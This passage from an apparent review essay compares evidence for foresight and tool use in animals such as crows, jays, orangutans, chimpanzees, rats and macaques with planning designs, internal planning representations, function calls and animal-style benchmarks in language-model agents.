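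The other six then learned a sequence of events. A crow saw the tube with food inside for one minute, then moved to the next compartment, where it could no longer see the tube. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or some food. After ten more minutes it could go back to the tube. If the tube held meat, the best choice was the stick. If the tube held only apple and there was meat among the five objects, the best choice was the meat. Four crows learned this, in 20 to 25 trials each.

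In the test, these four crows saw either the platform box or the dispenser instead of the tube. They had not seen either one in this sequence before. The correct tool was now the stone or the hook, depending on the apparatus, and the stick they had recently used to get meat was useless. Each crow had ten trials, five with each apparatus. One crow chose correctly in nine trials, two in seven and one in three. Random choice would give two correct answers on average.

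The crows may have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would leave only three options. Even then, a crow choosing at random would get seven or more right only about 2% of the time. The scores did not improve during the test, so the crows do not seem to have learned the answers from it. The main statistical weakness is that the positive result comes from just three birds.

Lind's model, as published, cannot produce this result. When the crow makes its choice, it sees the same five objects whichever apparatus it saw earlier, and the model assigns a single value to picking up each object. A crow that followed the model would therefore favour the same object on every trial, most likely the stick, whereas the successful crows switched between the stone and the hook.

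However, the model could switch too if a crow still remembered the apparatus after five minutes and this memory counted as part of the stimulus S. Training had taught the crows which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the platform box while looking at the stone could give picking up the stone a high value. The crow would be matching a tool to the last apparatus it saw, without representing that the apparatus would return ten minutes later. The design therefore rules out the explanation that crows simply take the most valuable tool, but not every explanation based on association.

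Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, but they think it unlikely because of the delays and the new combination of events. They suggest a control in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. The crow should still take the tool if it only matches tools to remembered apparatus, but should take the apple if it anticipates what it will find.

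### Caching for a need not yet felt

The ape and raven experiments have another limitation. The animals may already have wanted the food when they chose the tool, in which case they were acting on a present desire rather than planning for a future one. People can plan for desires they don't currently feel, as when someone who is full after a large dinner buys bread for breakfast.

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler set out in 1985, only humans can act to meet a future need that they do not have at the time. Zentall thinks the results with jays, apes and ravens contradict the hypothesis, but for the reason just given, the jay results matter most.

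Raby and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2007. Over six days, California scrub jays learned that one compartment had breakfast in the mornings and another had no food for the first two hours. The food during this period was powdered, so they could not hide any. On the sixth evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole food items, which they could hide in either compartment. According to the 2026 review *Time in mind*, the eight birds had already eaten their fill, yet they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast food, and the jays tended to hide each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

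The jays had only one chance to hide food, so they could not have learned from finding earlier caches. But Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, describe another possibility, called compensatory caching, in which jays tend to put food where they have seen less of it. Spreading food this way would protect it from thieves, and a jay could do it without thinking about the next morning.

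Other experiments tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by changing what the birds wanted. A jay that has eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in it but still wants others. In studies by Correia and colleagues in 2007 and by Cheke and Clayton in 2012, scrub jays and Eurasian jays preferred to hide a food that would be unavailable later, even when they had little appetite for it at the time.

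These jays recovered their caches between sessions, so they may have remembered what they had hidden, linked hiding it with the good result and repeated it next time. Suddendorf and Corballis also rejected the claim that scrub jays anticipate future desires. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they objected that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

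Results in other animals are mixed. Davies and Clayton report that squirrel monkeys passed a test of planning for a need they did not currently have, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. They also report that scrub jays hid more food where they had learned to expect no breakfast, but Canada jays did not.

### A test that supported neither explanation

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and compensatory caching would lead Eurasian jays to hide different foods. The jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, while the food on offer alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. One compartment might have peanuts on day 1, macadamias on day 4 and peanuts on day 7, so it would have macadamias on day 10 if the pattern continued. A jay that planned ahead should hide peanuts there, while a jay that compensated for the past should hide macadamias,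 because it had seen them there less often.

The six jays did neither. Their choices best fitted a model in which each bird had its own favourite food and ignored the compartment. The researchers then tried a simpler version, in which the jays found either food or an empty bowl. An even spread of caches again explained the results best, with a probability of 0.72 among the models they compared, against 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning.

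This study used a different species from the scrub jay study, required the jays to keep track of two cycles at once, and gave them visits of 15 minutes instead of two hours, so it was not a direct replication. Each bird had only one test per experiment, and in the first experiment one bird hid nothing and another hid a single nut. The results count against a large and robust effect in Eurasian jays, but they don't show that the scrub jays' behaviour in 2007 was a fluke.

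### A learning model for birds that cache

Lind's model does not cover caching, partly because it has no variable for hunger. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) presents one that does. Its simulated birds have separate hunger levels for different foods, a memory of what they hid where and how long ago, and adjustable preferences for hiding food in particular places, but they do not imagine future events.

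Two rules change these preferences. When a simulated bird is hungry for a food, its preference for hiding that food in the places available at that moment slowly increases. When it later looks for a cache, finding good food strengthens its preference for hiding food there, and finding spoiled food or nothing weakens that preference.

The hunger rule gives a simple explanation of the breakfast experiment. A jay that goes hungry in one compartment becomes more inclined to hide food there, and it still has this inclination when it gets the chance a few evenings later. Its past hungry mornings therefore leave it with food if it faces another.

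Brea and colleagues compared the model with 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. With ten times as many simulated birds as real ones, it reproduced 85–90% of the most important statistical results. A rival model that explicitly planned, by replaying a record of past events before hiding food, did no better. However, the researchers adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, and no single set of settings could account for the differences between experiments. The model shows that jays could behave as they do without imagining the future, but not that they do.

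### A hung-up tool and chimpanzees on the way to termites

Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, looked for evidence of foresight in what an ape does with its tool while it waits. Riau, an orangutan at Singapore Zoo, had made a 1.42-metre stick to rake in food. While waiting for more food, he at first held the stick or dropped it on the floor. He then began, without training, to wedge it into the mesh of his enclosure, and later found a narrower gap that held it better.

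In the experiment, Riau saw 12 pieces of fruit go into a container. The experimenter gave him two pieces at a time, with the container out of sight for a minute in between. After the last two, the experimenter showed him that the container was empty. Riau hung up the stick in 59 of 60 waits when fruit was still to come, but in only 1 of 12 cases after he had seen the empty container. He never hung up a smaller, lighter stick.

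Riau got no food just for hanging up the stick, so past rewards explain this less easily than they explain picking up a familiar tool. He seems to have been saving himself the effort of holding a heavy stick or climbing down to fetch it. But he was only one animal, the waits lasted a minute, and seeing fruit left in the container may have been enough to prompt him.

Wild chimpanzees prepare over longer distances. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues examined about 25 hours of video from termite nests in the Republic of Congo for *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (2023). The chimpanzees need a flexible probe made from a plant stem to fish for termites. At underground nests, they also need a stout stick to make a hole first.

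The chimpanzees brought 190 of the 239 probes whose origin the researchers could identify, or about 80%. They usually picked up the stout sticks at the nest, where earlier visitors had left them, but seven times they brought a stout stick and a probe together. They never brought a stout stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been no use. This suggests they had a particular kind of nest in mind before they arrived.

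But the cameras had a narrow view and often didn't show where a chimpanzee had collected its tool. Some chimpanzees may have seen the nest first and then gone to get a probe. Musgrave and colleagues also treat the behaviour as planning for a current need, since the chimpanzees were probably already hungry for termites. Adults and older adolescents arrived with 85% of their probes, and juveniles with 61%. The difference could be due to better foresight or to several more years of successful fishing.

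### Brain activity that runs ahead of the animal

All these experiments try to infer what an animal represents from its behavior. Recordings from the hippocampus show this more directly, at least for places. Rats, like chickadees, have place cells, which sometimes fire when the rat is away from the location they represent. If the cells for a series of locations fire in order, they trace a path that the rat is not currently walking.

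Davies and Clayton describe an experiment in which rats received a mild shock in part of a track. When the rats later approached that part, their place cells fired in a sequence that traced the path from where they were to where the shock had been, and the rats then avoided it. They also describe an experiment in which place cells traced a path to a remembered goal before the rat set off, and this path predicted the route it then took. The sequences occurred even when the route was new.

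This suggests a mechanism for planning in which the hippocampus runs through a possible path, and whether the rat associates the end of that path with food or danger influences whether it goes there. Lind's model doesn't run through possible paths, because it only looks up the values of what the animal perceives now. A sequence for a new route is also hard to explain as the replay of one past journey. And since the rats avoided the shock, the sequence leading to it cannot simply have been a command for their next movements.

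The recordings do not establish the whole mechanism. A rat approaching a dangerous place may simply be reminded of what happened there. Similar sequences occur during sleep, when they may help to strengthen memories. Boyle and Brown also caution that the hippocampus contributes to many abilities that do not obviously involve remembering particular events, so activity there does not by itself show that an animal is reliving the past or imagining the future.

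Even if rats use these sequences to plan, they are planning routes to goals that matter to them now. Rats appeared to fail tests of whether they could prepare for a need they did not yet have. Looking ahead along a route therefore doesn't seem to guarantee foresight about one's own future needs.

### Degrees of foresight

The evidence fits a graded view of foresight better than an all-or-nothing one, but animals' abilities can't be ranked on a single scale. One animal may prepare many hours ahead but only with one familiar tool, while another may choose between tools for different tasks but only a quarter of an hour ahead. The chimpanzees in Dufour and Sterck's study could save a tool but not an object for exchange. In an experiment that Musgrave and colleagues cite, captive apes made tools in advance, but fewer than two on average when they would need at least eight.

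Ranking species by these results is difficult. Osvath and Persson report that capuchins and two macaque species did poorly on tests that some apes have passed, and that one of the macaque species succeeded only after extensive training. But apes in such studies often have long experience with people and objects, and a test that suits one species may be unnatural for another.

Saving a tool or hiding food is also weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, since learning models can reproduce much of this behaviour. On the definition used here, an animal shows foresight only if it acts because it represents the future situation. The crows come closest to meeting this definition in a controlled experiment. Davies and Clayton also judge the evidence from the crow family to be the strongest, but they call the whole question highly controversial. The evidence that some animals prepare for particular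 future tasks is therefore reasonably good, although it depends heavily on a few birds. The evidence that they prepare for needs they do not yet feel is weaker, because the main result has not held up in other species of jay and a simple effect of past hunger could explain it.

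## Planning in language-model agents

Researchers have to infer an animal's plan from its behaviour or brain recordings, but they can often read a language-model agent's plan directly, because the model wrote it as text or a program computed it. However, a written plan may have little effect on what the agent does, and a model can also plan without writing anything down.

Agents get their plans in four main ways, which differ in how much of the planning the model does. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel for at most €500. The Thursday flight costs €180 and the Friday flight €260, and neither is refundable. Three nights in the hotel cost €360 from Thursday but €210 from Friday. The trip therefore costs €540 with the cheaper flight and €470 with the more expensive one.

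### Reasoning between actions

In the ReAct design, short for "reasoning and acting", the model writes a little reasoning before each tool call. The scaffold runs the same loop as in the repair of auth.ts. The plan consists of remarks scattered through the conversation, and the scaffold treats them like any other text.

In the Lisbon example, the model might reason that a cheap flight leaves more money for the hotel, and book the Thursday flight. If the next search shows a hotel price of €360 when only €320 is left, the agent discovers the failure after it has already paid for the flight. A more careful model would look up hotel prices first, but the scaffold doesn't require it to.

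### A written to-do list

With a to-do list, the model writes the steps in advance through a tool call. The scaffold stores the list, shows it to the user and may copy it back into the prompt. The model also determines when a step is marked as finished.

If the list reads "book flight, book hotel, check total", the agent discovers the problem at the second step, no earlier than with ReAct. Starting the list with "compare the total for both dates" would avoid the problem, but the scaffold does not set the order. The list is more useful on long tasks, where it can keep the budget in the prompt after the original request has dropped out.

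Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how Claude Code's planning tools changed with newer models. The first version gave the model a to-do list, but the model still lost track of its tasks, so engineers had the scaffold insert a reminder every five turns. With later models the reminders became a hindrance, because the models stuck to the list when they should have changed it. Anthropic replaced the list with tasks that several agents can share and the model can alter or delete. Claude Code now leaves out both the to-do list and the shared tasks by default for newer models, which, according to Anthropic, keep track of multi-step work without a written list.

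### Searching over possible actions

An agent that uses search compares several actions before committing to one. The model proposes the alternatives and usually scores them. The scaffold stores each alternative as a separate branch, chooses which branch to extend, and returns to an earlier one if the current branch scores badly.

For the Lisbon trip, the scaffold would have the model add a hotel to each flight option. The totals would be €540 for the Thursday trip and €470 for the other, so the scaffold would drop the Thursday branch before booking anything. But if the model guessed a hotel price of €250 for the Thursday trip instead of looking it up, that trip would seem to cost €430, and the scaffold would choose it. The mistake would show up only when the agent tried to book the room.

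An agent can safely look up a price, but it can't undo a non-refundable booking. Some systems therefore use a world model to predict an action's result. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite WebDreamer, which simulates how a website would respond. They say that such simulators improve decisions but add computation and may not match the model that chooses the actions.

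### A separate planning program

In the fourth design, the model translates the request into a formal description, and an ordinary planning program searches for the plan. Here the description would list the flights and hotels, require their dates to match and limit the total to €500. The scaffold passes it to the program, which looks for a combination that meets every condition. The scaffold then carries out the result or returns it to the model.

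The program rejects the Thursday trip by arithmetic. If the user had only €450, a program that checks every combination could also prove that no trip was possible, whereas the other designs might only fail to find one. This design's weak point is the translation. If the model leaves out a €40 baggage fee, the program will approve a Friday trip that really costs €510, and the error will not show up until the agent has to pay.

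### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line by improvising and finding a rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with planning, where the model picks the last word in advance and chooses the earlier words to fit it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when writing rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that represent particular concepts. They found that the model had planned for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit".

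Researchers found a representation of a future word in a language model and changed the output by changing that representation, which is stronger evidence of planning than a well-made rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The representation must cause the model to produce the future word, which they call forward planning. It must also shape the words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning.

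A follow-up from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found both in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers identified an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the pattern for "fight" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

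In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. It also became worse at rhyming poetry than a much smaller, intact model.

### Weaker evidence in open models

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models of different sizes from the open Qwen-3 family. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To get the grammar right, the model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the upcoming noun made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

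The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than before. These models seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second, which is close to improvising.

A model can also contain information about a future word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the upcoming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the largest models of three open families. They then replaced this state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines used the other rhyme. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect because the model kept relying on the last word of the first line.

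*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models. Part of its disagreement with Ma and Rui may be about definitions, since it looks for the rhyme at the end of the first line generally, while they ask whether the model uses the rhyme at the line break.

It is also unclear how far results about rhyme apply to other tasks. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) located planning in small models for rhyme but not for code or cooking. Its explanation is that rhyme sounds have distinct features, so models may plan in other subjects in ways that this method can't detect.

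### How many steps a model can plan without writing

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps language models can plan without writing anything down. The models were given a map with several equally long paths leading out from a centre. Given the far end of one path, a model had to name the first point after the centre on that path, which meant tracing the whole path.

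A tiny model trained from scratch learned to do this for paths that needed three steps of planning, and GPT-4o learned to do it for paths that needed five. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, managed seven steps after seeing a few examples. These figures are generous because a model only had to do detectably better than chance to pass.

When the researchers instead trained models to write out each step, the models solved paths of 20 steps, the longest in the study, after only 20 updates to their weights. The difficulty seems to be discovering the method without help. In earlier work by other researchers, small models learned to plan at least 15 steps internally when their training included easy paths as well as hard ones.

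### Comparison with animal foresight

When a rat's place cells trace a possible path, the alternative arises in the same brain that will move the rat. Likewise, the "rabbit" and "habit" features both arose inside the model that went on to write the line. But in an agent, alternatives can also come from outside the model. For example, a planning program may find a combination of flight and hotel that the model had not generated. Researchers also supply alternatives to animals in experiments, as when they lay out five objects for a crow to choose from.

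Animals and agents differ more in how they evaluate the alternatives. A rat avoids a path that leads to a remembered shock, and a jay's interest in a food depends on what it has recently eaten. An agent may use a score written by the model, or a program may calculate a total and compare it with the user's limit. The program's arithmetic is more reliable, but it covers only the costs that somebody included.

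An animal may drop a plan when it sees that the situation has changed. Riau, the orangutan who hung up his stick between pieces of fruit, almost never did so after seeing that the container was empty. An agent can respond to a change only if the scaffold puts information about it into the prompt or a program checks for it. Even then, a stored plan can interfere, as Claude Code's reminders did.

A model can also represent a change of course internally. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, the prompt gave a model a record of past choices between A and B and stated that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to repeat its last choice or switch. Patterns for repeating or switching appeared inside the model, and exchanging them reversed its choice. But the prompt had already named both options, so the model did not have to work out that it could give up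 its last choice.

### Does the scaffold supply the foresight?

One view is that the scaffold supplies foresight that the model lacks, since the same model might buy the Thursday ticket under ReAct but avoid it under a search. The opposing view is that the foresight was already in the model, because the model proposed both trips and the scaffold only prompted for them and kept a record. Guo and colleagues take a similar view of prompting, which they say brings out abilities a model has but can't reliably add missing knowledge or keep track of a changing situation. The history of Claude Code's to-do list also fits the second view, since the model wrote the items and newer models work without the list.

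In Xu and colleagues' experiment, models that wrote down their steps could plan much further ahead than models that did not, because each written step became input for the next. The scaffold gives an agent a similar advantage across calls by recording its plan. A later call can recompute an unwritten plan if the prompt still contains the same text, but may not be able to once the scaffold has replaced that text with a summary.

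Nor can a scaffold bring out an ability that is not there. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights to write a forecast before each action. When they taught it the format only in the final stages of training, it produced plausible forecasts that were poor guides to what would happen. They had more success when they first trained it on records of agents at work, with summaries of what came next inserted before the actions. Later they rewarded forecasts whose predicted milestones actually occurred, and scored the model's stated confidence with this formula:

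R = I − (q − I)²

Here q is the stated probability of success, and I is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that gives an 80% chance of success scores 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails, so unjustified confidence lowers the score. On search and mathematics tasks, the resulting model did better than models trained in more usual ways. An agent that writes "this trip will stay within budget" may have learned only what forecasts look like.

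The reply is therefore most convincing for ReAct and to-do lists, where the model produces all of the plan's content. In a search, the scaffold compares options and lets the agent go back, which the model might not manage alone. With a planning program, most of the looking ahead happens outside the model, so the claim that the scaffold supplies foresight is largely correct. The agent as a whole can then act on a representation of the future, even if the model represents very little of that future.

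Researchers could test whether a written plan guides an agent by changing the plan, as they did with the rhymes. They could delete "book hotel" from the agent's list and see whether it stops after booking the flight. If it still books the hotel, the list was not guiding it, and the agent must have relied on the model's own planning or on the user's request, which may still be in the prompt.

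## Tools: function calls and animal tool use

However an agent plans the trip to Lisbon, it needs tools to look up prices and book the flight. A model cannot look anything up or book anything until somebody connects it to software that can. These tools differ from the sticks and stones that animals use, because a crow can already see and peck before it picks up a stick.

### The four steps of a tool call

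A tool call depends on a description that the scaffold has put in the context window. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway*, give examples in a compact form:

get_weather(city_name: str) → weather: str

This gives the tool's name and shows that it takes a city's name and returns the weather, both as text ("str" is short for "string"). When an agent has five or ten tools, all the descriptions fit in the prompt. When it has hundreds, a search program often shortlists the relevant ones first, and the model can't choose a tool that the search missed.

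Next, the model writes a request in the required format, such as get_weather with the city "Lisbon". Models learn to do this from instructions and examples in the prompt, from training, or from both. At this point the model has only produced text.

The scaffold then detects the request and runs the program, or passes the request to a server that does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that better reasoning may help a model choose an action but does not determine what the tool is allowed to do or whether its result is accurate. For example, a model may write a booking request correctly even though the user never authorised the booking.

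Finally, the scaffold copies the result into the context window and calls the model again. In an early design that Wang and colleagues describe, the result replaced the request in the middle of the model's sentence. In the repair of auth.ts, the scaffold added it to the end of the conversation. In both cases, the model's only information about the result is the returned text, so if the server sends yesterday's weather without a date, the model has no way to detect that it is out of date.

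### Definitions of animal tool use

Biologists have argued for decades about what counts as a tool. In *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, Dani and Ramsey (2025) find that the early definitions share a basic structure in which a subject uses a tool to affect a target. A capuchin monkey hanging from a pole by its tail is not using a tool, because it is not using the pole to affect anything else.

The table shows how five definitions from their review apply to the agent's edit of auth.ts. The last defines "tooling", a narrower concept that Fragaszy and Mangalam proposed to replace tool use.

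| Definition | Main requirements | Does the edit qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, 1963 | Something outside the animal's body gives it an advantage by extending its movements or making them more efficient | Only if producing text counts as movement |
| Goodall, 1971 | An external object extends the mouth, beak, hand or claw in reaching an immediate goal | No, the model has no hand or beak to extend |
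| Alcock, 1972 | The animal handles a lifeless object to change another object's position or form more efficiently | Partly, since the file changes but the model handles nothing |
| Shumaker and colleagues, 2011 | The user holds and directly manipulates an external object, and orients it properly, to change a target more efficiently | No, the scaffold operates the editing program |
| Fragaszy and Mangalam, 2018 | The user grasps an object and deliberately uses body and object together to produce a mechanical effect | No, there is no grasp and no mechanical contact |

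Shumaker and colleagues wanted to exclude from tool use cases such as a rat pressing a lever for food, which takes little dexterity. A function call resembles a lever press because somebody else built the mechanism that does the work. But pressing a lever is much the same every time, while a model has to compose the details of each call, which is a little like orienting a tool correctly. For example, one wrong file name can spoil an edit.

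The 2011 definition also excludes hunting with a rifle, but not with a bow, because the rifle hunter does not directly manipulate the bullet. Dani and Ramsey find this hard to justify. If firing a rifle is tool use, the scaffold's part in carrying out a function call is a weaker reason to deny that the call is tool use.

Fragaszy and Mangalam complained that "tool use" covers too many kinds of behaviour to predict much about the animals that do it. In one experiment that Dani and Ramsey describe, woodpecker finches that used tools did no better on physical problems than finches that did not. The tool users did better on only one test of general learning. We would therefore learn little about a model's understanding by classing its function calls as tool use, even if the label were correct.

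Tooling is about how an object changes the user's movements and perception. Someone holding a screwdriver can turn a screw and feel it through the tool. A function call involves no such change. If a model controlled a robot that gripped a screwdriver, the screwdriver would be the tool, and the function that closes the gripper would do the job of a hand. *ToolDex* (Elmoghany, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the hand from the tool in a collection of recordings meant partly for training robots. It records the movements of each, along with what happens to the target.

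Dani and Ramsey want to keep the precision of tooling without excluding familiar cases such as throwing stones. They divide tool use by whether the animal keeps hold of the object or releases it, and by whether the object works by contact or by changing the flow of information. A crow that pulls prey out of a crevice with a twig keeps hold of a tool that works by contact, while a vulture that throws a stone at an egg releases one. A gorilla that tests the depth of water with a stick keeps hold of a tool that provides information. Ground squirrels that throw material to draw a snake's attention away from their burrow release a tool that changes the flow of information.

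For a model, the distinction between contact and information is more useful than the one between keeping and releasing, which does not apply because a model never holds anything. A request to read auth.ts resembles the gorilla's stick, since both provide information and leave the target unchanged.

Wang and colleagues adapt the 2011 definition for language models. They still require a tool to be external, but it no longer has to be held. They define a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the model, which the model uses by generating the call and its inputs. Every function call meets this definition because they wrote it with function calls in mind.

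### Tools that work as senses and limbs

Wang and colleagues divide a model's tools into those for perception, action and computation, though a tool can belong to more than one group. A calculator, a computation tool, is the most like an ape's stick because it improves an ability the model already has. A model can do some arithmetic without a calculator, just as an ape can reach some food without a stick. But a model cannot read or edit files without an interface.

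Whether the system is an agent may depend on which tools the model has. Wang and colleagues cite a textbook definition on which an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They conclude that a model with only computation tools arguably isn't an agent. Giving it tools to read and edit files could therefore make the whole system one. These tools are more like an animal's eyes and hands than like a stick it picks up, because an animal is already an agent before it uses a stick.

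A crow's brain may be a fairer comparison for a bare model than a whole crow, since the brain can't see or peck without a body either. This comparison leads to much the same conclusion. The brain and beak grow together, and the bird learns to peck with the beak it will always have, whereas an engineer can connect a model to a new booking service by supplying a program and a description, and disconnect it by deleting them.

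### Whether text is already an action

One reply is that a model acts whenever somebody reads its output. A chatbot that makes no tool call may still cause a user to book the Friday flight by recommending it.

Research on animals offers some support for this. Shumaker and colleagues considered adding to their definition that changing another organism's condition may include changing what it knows. They left this out as unnecessary, but accepted that some tools work this way. Dani and Ramsey also discuss an orangutan that kept handing a coconut to people, who kept giving it back. The orangutan then held a stick and, according to the original report, mimicked a person cutting the coconut open. If the performance led somebody to open the coconut, the orangutan would have changed the coconut by changing what a person knew.

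The reply is correct that a model can affect the world without a tool call. However, the recommendation reaches the user only because software displays it, and it would have no effect if the software discarded it. Displaying text is another connection that the scaffold provides, but it is one-way, since the model gets information about whether the user booked the flight only if a later prompt contains it. To act, a model therefore needs software that does something with its output, which may or may not be a tool interface.

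### Rakes and the monkey's map of its hand

Animals may come to treat a tool as part of the body. The best-known evidence is a study by Atsushi Iriki and colleagues, *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996). They trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded neurons that respond both to touch on the hand and to the sight of objects near it. Such a neuron's visual receptive field is the area in which a visible object makes it fire.

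Training a monkey to pull in food with a rake took about two weeks, according to Maravita and Iriki in *Tools for the body (schema)*. After a trained monkey had used the rake for five minutes, the visual receptive fields of some neurons expanded to include the whole rake. Other neurons, which respond to touch around the shoulder, began to respond to objects anywhere the rake could reach. Holding the rake without using it did not have this effect. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* adds that the expansion faded once the monkey went back to using its hand.

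In a later experiment, monkeys could see their hands only on a video monitor. The receptive fields formed around the image of the hand and, after the monkeys used a rake, extended along the image of the rake. When the researchers hid everything except a spot at the rake's tip, like a computer cursor, the fields formed around the spot. Maravita and Iriki conclude that the monkeys treated the image as an extension of their own bodies.

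*Against cortical reorganisation* disputes this interpretation. The original study used only two monkeys, and the researchers mapped the receptive fields by moving pieces of food towards and away from the hand. The neurons may therefore have been responding to the prospect of food, and their responses disappeared when an inedible object replaced it. The researchers also did not record small muscle movements or measure precisely whether the expansion of the receptive fields matched the rake's reach.

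In brain scans, by contrast, London street cleaners who use a litter-picking tool every day represent the tool as more distinct from a hand than novices do. The scans measured responses to videos, though, so the parts of the brain that control movement might still treat the tool differently. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* also warns against equating the feeling that a tool belongs to the body with the feeling of controlling it. A larger receptive field does not imply either feeling.

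Separate evidence indicates that learning to use a tool changes the brain. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* describes brain scans of three macaques learning to use a rake. Their grey matter increased by up to 17% in some places, and the first changes appeared after a week of intensive training.

The closest equivalent in a language model to a monkey learning to use a rake is training on examples of tool use, which changes the model's weights. Adding a tool's description to the prompt is more like handing a trained monkey a rake. Removing the rake or the description leaves the trained skill intact. But a monkey learns from using the rake, while an agent can call a tool thousands of times without changing its model's weights.

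### Making tools and using them in sequence

Some animals make their tools. New Caledonian crows make two types of hook for catching prey, as Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*. Animals can also use tools in sequence. For example, chimpanzees fishing for termites can open an underground nest with a stout stick before inserting a probe.

Agents can do something similar with function calls. Wang and colleagues describe a weather request that uses the result of another call, which looks up the local time in Pittsburgh, and a request to buy a ticket that repeats until it succeeds. Models can also write programs and then call them as tools, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did with programs for solving games. Unlike a crow's hook, such a program can be copied exactly and will not wear out.

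A crow can make a hook with its beak, but a model needs one existing tool to save a program it writes and another to run it. The new program normally has only the permissions that the scaffold gives it. If the scaffold blocks internet access, a program written to check flight prices online will not work.

### Language models in tests designed for animals

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that tests designed for people can make AI systems seem more or less capable than they are. They recommend borrowing methods from animal research, which has faced this problem for decades. Boyle and Brown give the example of gibbons, whose hands are poorly shaped for picking things up off the ground. Gibbons did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick and use it to drag food towards them, which seemed to show that they did not understand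 the task. When researchers put the objects at shoulder level, gibbons did as well as the other apes.

Three language models did worse overall than children in Animal-AI, which recreates animal experiments in a simulated 3D arena. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the models 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already done. The models received images of the arena and wrote commands such as Go(10) or Turn(90), which software converted into movements. They completed some of the simplest tasks, which involved finding food or choosing between rewards, but almost always failed the hardest level, which required using objects as tools.

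The interface may partly explain the models' poor results, as with the gibbons. A model received only one image after each set of commands, so if it turned halfway round, it could miss food along the way. The children could adjust their movements continuously. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

Newer models have done much better on simpler tests. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine rodent experiments into maps made of text characters and did not tell the models the goal of each task. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 38.0% for random actions and roughly 78.9% for rodents. In an eight-arm maze with food in four arms, it succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for rodents. But on a task that requires moving to another compartment after a warning signal, most of the leading models scored only 10–40%,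 compared with about 70% for rats.

These scores don't establish that Claude is better than a rat at these tasks. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves, and rodents have to move through a real maze. The models' scores also use only the best of three ways of displaying each task. Using a single display lowers them by about 5–15 percentage points, which could put Claude below the rodents.

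The interface affected a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even more. The model succeeded in 57% of trials when the prompt included only the latest observation and actions, and in 27% when it included the last ten. When the model had to choose 16 actions at a time, it succeeded in 20%. These figures come from only 15 trials per task, but the differences are large enough that Bugaud treats the results as measuring the model and its interface together.

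None of the nine rodent tasks involves using a tool. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on physical tools by showing them pictures of cluttered workshops, kitchens and other places and asking which tools a job required and in what order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 13 models, got 21.0% of the questions completely right. Its score was 34.5% on jobs that needed two tools and 0.5% on jobs that needed six or more. A common error was choosing a tool with a similar function to the correct one.

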